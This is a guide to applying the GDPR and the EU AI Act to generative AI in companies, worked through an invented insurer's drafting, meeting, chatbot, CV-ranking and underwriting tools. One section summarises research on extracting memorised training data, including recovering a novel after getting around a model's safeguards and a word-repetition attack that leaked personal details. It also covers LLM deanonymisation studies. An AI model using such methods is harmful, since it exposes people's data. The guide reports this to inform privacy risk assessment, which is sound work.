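# Using generative AI inside companies under the GDPR and the EU AI Act

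## The two laws and five everyday uses of generative AI

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code in answer to a request. Companies use it to draft letters, take minutes, answer customers and sort files. Two European Union (EU) laws affect nearly all of this work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations do with information about people. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use. Both bind companies directly in every member state, without national laws to implement them.

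The two laws come from different legal traditions, which causes much of the friction between them. *EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026), a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the AI Act as product safety law that also takes individual rights into account, and the GDPR as a direct statement of fundamental rights. Under the GDPR, a person whose data a company has mishandled can demand access, correction or deletion from that company. The AI Act gives individuals few rights and mostly applies earlier, to the firm that builds the system. For risky uses, that firm must test and document the system before selling it, much as a maker of lifts or toys must.

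### Information about people: the GDPR

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. This includes a policyholder's name and claim number. It also includes a line in meeting notes about the new claims manager who is off sick, if a reader could work out who that is. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which no longer relate to an identifiable person. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with extra information kept separately, and the GDPR normally still applies to them when held by a company that has that extra information.

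Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's instructions, as a payroll bureau or cloud host typically does. The controller needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 to process the data. It must also settle on a purpose and keep to it, use no more data than the purpose needs, keep the data accurate, and tell people how it uses their data. Stricter rules apply to special categories of sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership, which a company may process only under an exception in Article 9.

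These rules predate generative AI and none is specific to it, so regulators have had to work out how the existing concepts apply. Each member state has a data protection authority, and these authorities agree common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which the GDPR set up. Its tasks include issuing guidelines and advising the European Commission, the EU's executive (EDPB, 2026). In July 2026 it adopted a consultation draft on collecting web pages to train AI. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) applies the GDPR's ordinary principles one by one, from purpose and transparency to accuracy, and treats collecting, storing, organising and retrieving personal data all as processing. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has taken much the same approach. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report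 on five years of supervising AI projects, arranges its observations under GDPR concepts such as legal basis, data minimisation and the right to object.

### Systems and their uses: the AI Act

Article 3(1) of the AI Act defines an AI system, in essence, as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Two roles matter for most companies. The provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses an AI system under its authority in a professional activity. A firm that buys a chatbot is normally a deployer, and the chatbot's maker is the provider.

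The duties of both depend on the level of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out four levels. The first consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second is high-risk AI systems, whose uses the Act lists as risky for health, safety or fundamental rights. These carry extra duties, such as risk management and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as a surgical robot, or because its use appears in Annex III, which covers sensitive fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of insurance. The third level covers systems subject to disclosure under Article 50, which is meant to ensure that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at a deepfake. The fourth covers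 everything else, such as spelling correctors and tools that rewrite emails. For these, a company has few duties under the Act beyond measures to support its staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge they need to use such tools sensibly.

The risk levels apply to uses, so the same language model can fall under several of them. Using it to shorten an email carries almost no duties, but it becomes part of a high-risk system when a software firm builds it into a product that sorts CVs. More than one level can apply to the same system. For example, a high-risk system that converses with applicants must also disclose that it is a machine.

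The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many systems. Large language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models are the usual examples. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no such chapter. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it during negotiations, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026. The chapter's duties, mostly documentation and a copyright policy, fall on the model's provider. A company that only uses the model through a finished product does not take them on.

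### Which law gives way

Most everyday uses of generative AI involve personal data, so it matters how the two laws relate. Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to personal data processed in connection with the Act, and "this Regulation shall not affect Regulation (EU) 2016/679", which is the GDPR. The only exceptions are Articles 4a and 59 of the AI Act. This wording dates from July 2026, when the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the AI Omnibus, replaced the original paragraph.

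Checking whether a recruitment tool disadvantages an ethnic minority may require data on applicants' ethnicity, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies. The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, so far as the processing is strictly necessary for that purpose. A company may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data would not suffice, and it must record why other data would not have worked. No other party may have access to the sensitive data, which on a plain reading stops a company from sending them to the tool's vendor for testing. The company must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission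 had proposed a looser test than strict necessity and that the Parliament and the Council restored the stricter one.

The exception is narrower than the phrase "without prejudice" suggests, because the conditions of Article 4a apply in addition to the GDPR's. Article 59 is even narrower, and few ordinary companies will rely on it. It lets developers reuse personal data for certain public-interest AI projects inside a regulatory sandbox, a testing programme that an authority supervises.

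The GDPR applies in full to nearly everything else. Complying with the AI Act does not give a company a legal basis for processing personal data, and using a tool that the AI Act barely regulates can still breach the GDPR from the first day. Delays to the AI Act do not postpone the GDPR. A separate proposal, the Data Omnibus, would amend the GDPR, but the EU's legislators have not yet adopted it.

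### Dates, and why some of them moved

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The table combines European Parliament Research's timeline with Cooley's comparison of old and new deadlines.

| Date | What begins to apply | What the AI Omnibus changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy, the first eight bans | Softer wording on literacy; date unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance, most penalties | Date unchanged |
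| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including disclosure under Article 50; enforcement starts | High-risk duties taken out of this date |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; machine-readable marking of output from generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | Ban is new; marking put back four months |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | Moved from 2 August 2026 |
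| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I | Moved from 2 August 2027 |

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025. The final text appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have begun. Guides from before that summer therefore give outdated dates.

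The postponement happened mainly because the standards, authorities and certification bodies needed for compliance were not ready. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one can presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. According to European Parliament Research, the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Member states were also late in setting up the national authorities that supervise the rules and the bodies that certify systems. In recital 40 of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date of August 2026 risked a significant rise in costs that the date did not justify.

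One standard has come out since then, in October 2026. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. The rest are still in development. The new dates are fixed in the law and apply whether or not the standards are ready, so another shortage of standards is possible in late 2027. This time it would affect companies unless legislators intervened again.

The postponement applies to the duties of both deployers and providers, but only to those in the high-risk chapter. A company that puts a new chatbot into service today is already subject to the disclosure rules, and the ban on emotion recognition at work has applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office, a part of the Commission, sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. An ordinary company that uses such a system remains under its national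 authority.

### Guidance on the two laws together

Article 2(7) settles which law prevails but not how a company should satisfy both at once, for instance whether one risk assessment can cover both. The EDPB and the Commission have been writing joint guidelines on this. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* trace the project to an EDPB statement of December 2024. In October 2025, the report on the EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirmed that the Board was working on a text with the AI Office.

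The date has slipped ever since. In November 2025 the head of the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, expected publication early in 2026 (Bertuzzi and Brandstätter, 2025, *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*). By January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS were referring to guidelines "later this year", and the EDPB included them in its 2026–2027 programme. In March a Commission official said that the work would not wait for the amendments to the laws and that a draft would go out for consultation in the coming months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). In June Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, still thought that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. She also describes a Dublin conference where Gintarė Pažereckaitė, an EDPB legal officer, outlined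 the planned contents: transparency, risk assessments, bias detection and accountability, with concrete examples.

As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a published draft of the joint guidelines. Pliauškaitė's 3 December survey of November's digital news from the EU institutions, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, does not mention them. A public consultation has to take place between the draft and the final text, so adoption in 2026 no longer looks possible. Until the guidelines are adopted, companies have to interpret the two laws together on their own.

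### How company data reach a model

How either law applies depends largely on how a company's data reach the model. The simplest way is through the prompt, the text and any attached files that a user or program sends to the model with each request. An employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chat window has put personal data in a prompt.

Retrieval automates the pasting by using software to find passages in the company's own documents that seem relevant to the question and add them to the prompt for the model to use. The model doesn't change, and once someone deletes a document from the collection, the model can no longer use it in later answers. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on the company's own data, which changes the model's parameters, its internal numbers. Information learned this way is much harder to find and remove, so fine-tuning calls for more care when the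 data are about people.

### An insurer and its five tools

From here on, the test case is an invented insurer with 400 employees in one EU country, selling motor, home and life policies. It trains no models of its own and buys all its AI tools from suppliers, so it starts out as a deployer under the AI Act. It is over the 250-employee limit for small and medium-sized enterprises. It might qualify as a "small mid-cap", a class of somewhat larger firms to which the AI Omnibus extended some relief, but that also depends on its turnover and balance sheet.

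The company's most widely used tool is a drafting assistant inside the word processor. When staff ask it for a letter or a summary, it retrieves passages from the shared drives, which hold contracts, claims correspondence and the occasional personnel file. The AI Act imposes almost no obligations on this use, but the GDPR imposes many because the assistant can bring up a document that the person asking had never thought to look for or should not read.

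The second tool joins video meetings, transcribes them and writes a list of actions. It captures voices, names and whatever people mention, including a colleague's illness. Some participants work for other firms and never chose the tool. The AI Act also places almost no obligations on this use. That would change if the insurer switched on a feature that guesses from a speaker's voice whether they are angry or bored, because the Act generally bans emotion recognition at work.

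A chatbot on the insurer's website answers questions about cover. It retrieves information from the policy conditions and, once a customer has logged in, from that customer's file. The disclosure rules apply, so customers must be able to tell that they are writing to an AI system. Customers also volunteer information, such as a diagnosis in a question about travel cover.

The personnel department has a tool that reads CVs and cover letters, scores them against the job advertisement and ranks the applicants. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use in employment. The supplier has offered to fine-tune the model on the insurer's past hiring decisions, which would lead the model to reproduce the department's preferences and quite possibly its prejudices.

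The last tool summarises applications for life insurance. An applicant fills in a health questionnaire and often encloses doctors' reports. The tool condenses the file to a page for the underwriter, the employee who decides whether to insure the person and at what price. Nearly every line of the file is health data, a special category under the GDPR. Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems intended for risk assessment and pricing of individuals in life and health insurance. The supplier maintains that its product only summarises and that the underwriter does the assessing. It is unclear whether this takes the tool off the list, because an underwriter with forty files to get through may rely on the summary and never open the original.

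## Personal data in prompts, outputs and models

If a clerk pastes a letter containing personal data into a drafting assistant, the GDPR applies to the letter. It also applies to the assistant's answer if that contains personal data. Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether it applies to the model itself, which its maker trained on vast amounts of text, much of it about real people. In all three cases, the test is whether anyone could identify the people concerned.

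### When a person is identifiable

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft that the Board adopted on 7 July 2026, give the most detailed official reading of the GDPR's definition of personal data. They examine the definition's two conditions in turn, first whether information relates to a person and then whether that person is identifiable.

Information can relate to a person through its content, its purpose or its effect. A medical report relates to the patient through its content. A car's service record also relates to the mechanic if someone uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Much of an insurer's paperwork relates to people in the same way. For example, a surveyor's report on a roof relates to the householder because the insurer uses it to decide what to pay.

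Identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. The EDPB gives the example of a street on a security camera where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both, so the combination identifies that person in that street.

A person is also "identifiable" if somebody could identify them later. Under recital 26 of the GDPR, the test covers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to do so. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, excludes a means if the risk of identification is in reality insignificant, because the law prohibits it or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Help from others also counts. If a business partner lacks the skill to re-identify people but could easily hire a specialist, the EDPB includes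 the specialist's technique among the partner's means.

Under the draft, a contract clause that forbids re-identification does not count as a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical measures. The EDPB is also wary of the claim that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. Even a statutory ban on re-identification carries little weight where there is evidence that people ignore it.

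The same test applies to outputs. "Green is a popular colour" is about nobody, but if someone concludes from it that Connor likes green, that conclusion is personal data. A language model draws a similar conclusion when it combines general patterns with a CV to judge one applicant. The CV tool's scores are therefore personal data, as are the summaries of life insurance applications. A false statement about a named customer also relates to that customer.

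### The judgment in EDPS v SRB

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on whether pseudonymised data, such as files with codes in place of names, are personal data for everyone who holds them or only for those who can undo the coding.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB) is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the resolution of Banco Popular Español in 2017, it had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors, and in 2018 it invited them to comment. They proved their identity in one phase and submitted their comments in another. According to the judgment on Lexploria, a case law database, each comment carried a random 33-digit code, and the staff who read the comments could not see who had written them. In June 2019 the SRB passed 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Deloitte received the codes but not the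 key linking them to the people who had commented.

The SRB's privacy statement had not named Deloitte as a recipient. Five people complained to the EDPS, who found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform people of the possible recipients of their data. The General Court annulled that decision in 2023, and the EDPS appealed. The case arose under Regulation 2018/1725, which binds the EU's own institutions, but the Court of Justice held that the regulation's definition of personal data must have the same meaning as the GDPR's.

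The CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) sets out three findings, the first being that a personal opinion is by nature closely linked to the person who holds it, so the EDPS did not need to examine the purpose or effect of each comment. The Court relied on an earlier case in which an examiner's remarks on an exam script related to both the candidate and the examiner. By the same logic, a loss adjuster's note that a claimant "seemed evasive" is personal data about both of them.

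The Court then held that pseudonymised data are not personal data in all cases and for every person. For the SRB, which had the key, the comments remained personal. For Deloitte they might not be, provided it could neither lift the protective measures nor identify the commenters in some other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. Chiara (2025) calls this a "relative" approach in the case note *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*. The EDPS had objected that it would let controllers take data out of the law's reach by passing them on. The Court answered that if the data may be passed on to someone who could reasonably identify the people, they are personal data both for that transfer and for whatever the new recipient does with them.

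The last finding went against the SRB. Controllers must name recipients when they collect personal data, partly so that people can decide whether to provide it. The Court therefore judged identifiability from the controller's side at the time of collection, so the SRB should have named Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. Likewise, an insurer that sends coded claims to an AI supplier must cover the supplier in its privacy notice.

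No court has since applied the two conditions to Deloitte. The Court of Justice referred the case back to the General Court (EUR-Lex, *Case C-413/23 P*, 2025), but the SRB dropped it in January 2026 (Newman, *Single Resolution Board drops appeal at EU court against data transfers*, 2026). The withdrawal came at the parties' request (LaCasse, *SRB pseudonymization case withdrawn from EU General Court*). Companies therefore have the principle but no example from the courts of how hard identification must be.

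### Coded data in a supplier's hands

In the ordinary case, where a supplier handles data on a customer's behalf, the EDPB's draft says that whether the data is personal depends on the customer's perspective. The insurer can identify its claimants, so the coded file is personal data both for the insurer and for its processor, the supplier of the drafting assistant. The rules on processors and on transfers abroad therefore still apply, although the judgment might seem to suggest that a supplier receiving only codes holds no personal data.

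The EDPB illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on its behalf, and the records are personal data for both. In the second, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, which decides for itself what to do with them and never returns them. Whether those records are personal data for the institute depends on its own ability to identify patients.

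This is the EDPB's reading, and the Court has not confirmed it. In EDPS v SRB, the EDPS argued that Deloitte's perspective was irrelevant because it worked for the SRB under a contract. The Court decided the point on other grounds and did not examine that argument. The EDPB relies instead on the purpose of the GDPR, reasoning that the law regulates processors so that controllers cannot escape it by outsourcing. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom* (2026) welcomes parts of the draft but finds it less helpful on processors. It also notes that the draft requires more evidence from companies that rely on a legal prohibition or on a recipient's lack of interest in re-identification.

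An insurer has little to gain from testing the point, because it would normally sign a processor contract with its AI supplier anyway, and the authorities that would investigate it also agreed the draft.

### Three criteria for anonymous data

To test whether data are anonymous, the EDPB draft revises three criteria that the Board's predecessor set out in 2014.

The data meet the criterion of *no record isolation* if they contain no unique combination of values relating to a single person. A record is everything in the data known to concern the same individual. The more a record contains, the more likely it is to be unique, so long free text is more likely to fail the criterion. A ten-page claim file, for example, can contain dozens of facts about one household, and hardly any other file will contain the same combination.

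*No linkage* concerns whether data can be matched with information held elsewhere. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute keeps a table of diagnoses with each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. Someone who knows those three facts about a neighbour, and knows that the neighbour is in the table, may be able to learn the diagnosis. The institute examines who might obtain the table, including through error or hacking, and considers it extremely unlikely that any of them would know which patients took part.

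*No inference* requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data. Suppose a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total, and an internal report shows that there are six engineers and that five of them, who form a product team, earn €480,000 of that total. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000, although neither contains an individual's salary.

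Many inferences are harmless because they rest on knowledge about people in general. The EDPB offers a way to check whether an inference depends on a particular person's data. Let D be the original dataset and D′ the same dataset without that person's records. Applying the anonymisation procedure A to both gives A(D) and A(D′). A conclusion about the person cannot depend on their data if it follows equally well from A(D′), but if it follows only from A(D), the data still relate to them. For example, a bank may learn from old loans which kinds of borrower tend to default, and apply this to a new applicant. This does not reveal anything about the applicant from the old data, but the bank's prediction about them is still personal data.

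Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous. If the data fail one, the company looks more closely at whether that failure allows anyone to single out a person. The company may use a simplified version of the test that ignores who is likely to have access to what, but it may then treat some anonymous data as personal. It may instead examine each likely holder separately, which is more exact but easier to get wrong. If only part of a dataset is anonymous and the company does not handle the parts separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data.

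Anonymising personal data is processing, so a company that strips names from claims files needs a legal basis for doing so, and an Article 9 exception if the files contain health data. It must keep records of the method and its tests, and should not describe data as "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. The EDPB also advises periodically reassessing whether people can be identified. It expects AI, especially agents, to make re-identification cheaper and to speed up the gathering of scattered public information.

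The Board invited comments on its draft anonymisation guidelines until 30 October 2026 and has not yet published a final version. Its report on the 11 November plenary does not cover anonymisation. The Board's consultation on how the GDPR interacts with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, closed on 31 October 2025, according to the EDPB (2026). The Board announced the final text of those guidelines on 21 September 2026, almost eleven months later. At that rate, the final anonymisation guidelines would arrive in autumn 2027.

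The companion guidelines on pseudonymisation from 2025 were still in their consultation version in February 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). The statutory definition looks more stable because member states want to keep the GDPR's wording, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the Board finishes, the draft is not binding, but it is the best available guide to what an authority would ask.

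### Whether a model contains personal data

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one on a server is not processing under the GDPR. Training splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model's parameters to reflect how tokens tend to follow one another. On the authority's view, the parameters contain no record of any particular person, and a model that outputs a correct fact about someone has assembled the sentence from probabilities. The authority accepted that attacks can sometimes recover training text, but doubted that this made the model itself personal data. On this view, people could exercise their GDPR rights over prompts and outputs, but not over the model.

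The EDPB took a different position in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request, and declined to treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk that somebody extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from it, and the risk that somebody obtains such data by querying it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant, given all the means reasonably likely to be used. National authorities decide case by case on the developer's evidence, such as how it selected and filtered the training data and how the model withstood known attacks. A model designed to supply information about the people in its training data cannot count as anonymous.

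Part of the disagreement is factual and depends on how much training text people can extract from a model and how much effort that takes. Researchers have since measured this.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. For Llama 3.1 70B, whose parameters Meta publishes, that probability was above one half for passages making up 42% of the first Harry Potter novel. However, the researchers found that even the largest models had not memorised most books. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tested commercial systems with safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They recovered about 96% of the same novel nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around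 its safeguards. They recovered about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from Grok 3, but only 4% from GPT-4.1.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that parameters hold only loose statistical associations. They are weaker evidence about ordinary people's data, because repetition makes memorisation much more likely, and a famous novel appears on the web in many copies while a policyholder's phone number might appear once. However, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues made an earlier version of ChatGPT repeat a word until it began to emit training text. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal details, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

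Developers can limit memorisation by training a model with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a model trained with a given piece of text behaves almost the same as one trained without it. This is close to the EDPB's comparison of A(D) and A(D′). Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, was trained this way from the start, and its developers detected no memorisation when they prompted it with 50-token excerpts from its training data. However, the method reduced the model's quality to roughly that of ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee applies to individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, so it gives weaker protection to people who appear in many documents.

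The case-by-case test fits this evidence better than the Hamburg thesis, since the amount of text that can be extracted varies from almost nothing to almost a whole book. If the insurer uses a model on the supplier's servers, it never holds the parameters, and its main concern is the model's output. If it installs an open model on its own machines, it should ask the developer for evidence of extraction tests before assuming that the model stores no personal data.

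Fine-tuning calls for more caution. If the insurer accepted the supplier's offer for the CV tool, the training data would be a small set of files about identifiable applicants. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) found that models fine-tuned on court cases, health reviews and emails still leaked about 3% of the personal details, even with differential privacy applied to each sentence.

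### One claim file, three prompts

Suppose a policyholder who runs the only bakery in a village files an insurance claim for a kitchen fire. The file contains her name and address, the date of the fire, a witness statement from a neighbour, the adjuster's opinion of her account and a doctor's note on her son's asthma. A clerk wants the AI drafting assistant to write a letter refusing part of the claim.

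If the clerk pastes in the whole file, the prompt clearly contains personal data about the policyholder, her son, the neighbour and the adjuster. The doctor's note is special category data.

The clerk might instead replace the names, address and policy number with codes. The insurer has the key, so the file is still personal data for the insurer and, on the EDPB's reading, for its processor. A supplier that used the text for its own purposes could treat it as non-personal only if it met the two conditions from EDPS v SRB. It probably could not, because it could identify the household within minutes from the mention of the village's only baker, the date of the fire and a local newspaper report.

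The remaining option is to leave the claimant out of the prompt: "Draft a polite letter refusing the part of a fire claim that concerns wear and tear, and quote the relevant exclusion." Nothing in this prompt distinguishes the baker from other claimants. The clerk then adds the baker's details to the letter inside the insurer's own system. Some personal data may remain, because the supplier's log could show which employee sent the request and when, and the insurer could match that to the claim.

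| Prompt | In the insurer's hands | Supplier acting for the insurer | Supplier using the text for its own purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | Personal data, including health data | Personal data | Personal data |
| File with codes | Personal data | Personal data, on the EDPB's draft reading | Personal data if the remaining details identify her |
| Question without details | Normally nothing about the claimant; log data about the clerk | The same | The same, if the log is separate |

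The last version works only if a person or a local program writes the summary. If the clerk first asks the assistant to condense the file, the supplier receives all of it. The precaution can also fail if the assistant retrieves the claim file from the shared drives on its own.

### How well software removes identities

Few employees will remove personal details from every prompt by hand, so suppliers offer software that detects and masks them before the prompt leaves the company. Good tools do well on direct identifiers. *Deidentifying Medical Documents with Local, Privacy-Preserving Large Language Models* (Wiest, Leßmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of open models on 250 clinical letters, in which the best model removed about 99% of the characters that carried identifying information. However, the test covered only one type of document, and in a small minority of letters a single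 missed surname is enough to identify someone.

The larger weakness of sanitisation is that the remaining context can still identify a person. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) used a few known facts about a person to find that person's record in a sanitised collection, then measured how much of the original content the record still disclosed. A commercial Microsoft Azure tool left 74% of the information in one set of medical records unprotected. The tool had masked most names and numbers, but the symptoms, habits and events that remained were enough to make a match.

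Language models make such matches easier. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave models Reddit comments and asked them to infer attributes such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues linked accounts on the forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles after removing direct identifiers. They found up to 68% of the correct matches, and nine in ten of the matches they made were right. Older methods found almost none.

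The rates would not apply directly to the insurer's files, because those users had written a lot in public, whereas a claim file is a private document in an adjuster's words. But a claim file often contains the dates, places, occupations and unusual events that make matching possible. Automatic masking is a useful safeguard because it reduces what leaks if a prompt reaches the wrong people, but the insurer should assume that masked claim files are still personal data. It can measure the remaining risk by masking a sample of its own files and asking a colleague to identify the people in them with a search engine and a language model.

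## Who is responsible: the company and its AI supplier

Since even masked claim files are probably personal data, the insurer has to know who is responsible for them once a supplier receives them. Usually the insurer is the controller under the GDPR and the deployer under the AI Act, while the supplier is the processor under the GDPR and the provider under the AI Act. The two laws assign these roles by different tests, so a company's role can change under one law and stay the same under the other.

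### Two pairs of roles

Under the GDPR, whoever decides why and how to process personal data is the controller. This depends on the facts, so a supplier that uses the data for its own purposes is a controller for that use, even if it is a processor under the contract. The same supplier can be a processor for one operation and a controller for another.

Whether a company is a provider under the AI Act depends on who developed the system, or had it developed, and under whose name it came onto the market or into use. It does not depend on whose data the system processes. A supplier that starts training on its customers' prompts therefore becomes a controller under the GDPR, but its role as provider under the AI Act stays the same. An insurer that puts its own name on a chatbot may become a provider even though nothing about the data has changed.

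| Arrangement | Company under the GDPR | Supplier under the GDPR | Company under the AI Act | Supplier under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business account | Controller | Processor | Deployer | Provider |
| Employee's private account, used for work | Normally controller for passing the data on | Controller | Deployer if it allows the use; unclear if it forbids it | Provider |
| Supplier reuses inputs to train or improve its products | Controller, including for passing the data on | Processor for the service, controller for the reuse | Deployer | Provider |
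| Open model on the company's own servers | Controller | No role in the company's prompts | Deployer, and normally also provider of the tool | Provider of the model |

If an insurer's claims handler pastes a letter into a free chatbot through a private account, the consumer terms bind the employee and the supplier, and the insurer has no contract with the supplier. The supplier decides what happens to the text, so it is a controller. The insurer is usually still responsible for the disclosure, because the employee was handling the claim on its behalf. The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use does not cover a claims letter. If the insurer has banned the tool, it is less clear whether the insurer is its deployer, since the definition requires use "under its authority".

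When a company runs an open model in-house, the supplier no longer handles its data, but the company can take on an additional role under the AI Act. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), a guide for smaller companies from the German project TRAIBER.NRW, concludes that a company running a language model on its own servers for its staff is generally a provider, even without substantial changes to the model. This is because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. The company is then the provider of the AI system, meaning the tool built around the model. The model's developer remains the provider of the general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the guide, an ordinary drafting tool should involve little extra work beyond making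 clear to users that they are dealing with AI. The duties would be much heavier for a high-risk use, and a company can also become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the purpose of a tool it has bought.

Some developers exclude the EU from their licences. If a company obtains such a model outside the EU and builds it into a system that it puts into service in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the provider of the model as well. This applies only if the exclusion is clear and unequivocal, so the insurer should read an open model's licence before anyone downloads it.

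The insurer's website chatbot is a less obvious case. *Responsible AI in Business* warns that a company can quickly become a provider by putting its own logo on a thin layer of software around someone else's model. If a software firm builds the chatbot to the insurer's order and it appears on the site as the insurer's own assistant, the insurer may well be the provider. It would then have to ensure that the chatbot is designed to tell customers they are writing to a machine. If the insurer embeds a finished product that carries the supplier's brand, it is a deployer. The contract can record the parties' roles, but they cannot choose those roles by agreement.

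### What a processing contract must contain

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance. The two must have a binding contract in writing, for which an electronic form is enough. It has to state the subject matter and duration of the processing, its nature and purpose, the types of personal data and the categories of people concerned. Under Article 28(3) it must also oblige the supplier to:

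- process the data only on the customer's documented instructions, including for transfers abroad, unless EU or national law requires otherwise;
- bind the people who handle the data to confidentiality;
- take appropriate security measures;
- respect the conditions for using subcontractors;
- help the customer respond when people exercise their rights;
- help the customer with security, breach notifications and DPIAs;
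- delete or return the data at the end of the service, whichever the customer chooses;
- provide the information that shows compliance, and allow audits.

Subcontractors that handle the data are called "sub-processors". The supplier needs the customer's prior written authorisation to use them, either for each one or in general. With a general authorisation, the supplier must tell the customer in advance about new or replacement sub-processors so that the customer can object. The supplier must also bind each sub-processor to the same data protection obligations, and it stays fully liable to the customer if a sub-processor breaches them.

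AI products often depend on a long chain of suppliers. The firm that sells the insurer its CV tool may send each CV to a model company, which may run its model in a third company's data centre. The insurer contracts only with the seller, but it needs to know about the other two companies before signing.

"Documented instructions" can be harder to define for a language model than for a payroll service, whose task hardly varies. A drafting assistant's task depends on what the user asks, and an administrator can add web search or a new data source by changing a setting. The insurer should therefore treat the settings as part of its instructions and keep a record of them.

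Even with a good contract, the insurer can face claims. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, if a controller and a processor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, the injured person can recover full compensation from either, and the one who pays can reclaim the other's share.

### The Commission's use of Microsoft 365

Large suppliers offer standard contracts, and few customers can rewrite them. The most detailed official examination of such a contract concerned the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365. The EDPS began the examination in May 2021, issued its decision on 8 March 2024, and summarised the decision in the press release *European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 infringes data protection law* (2024).

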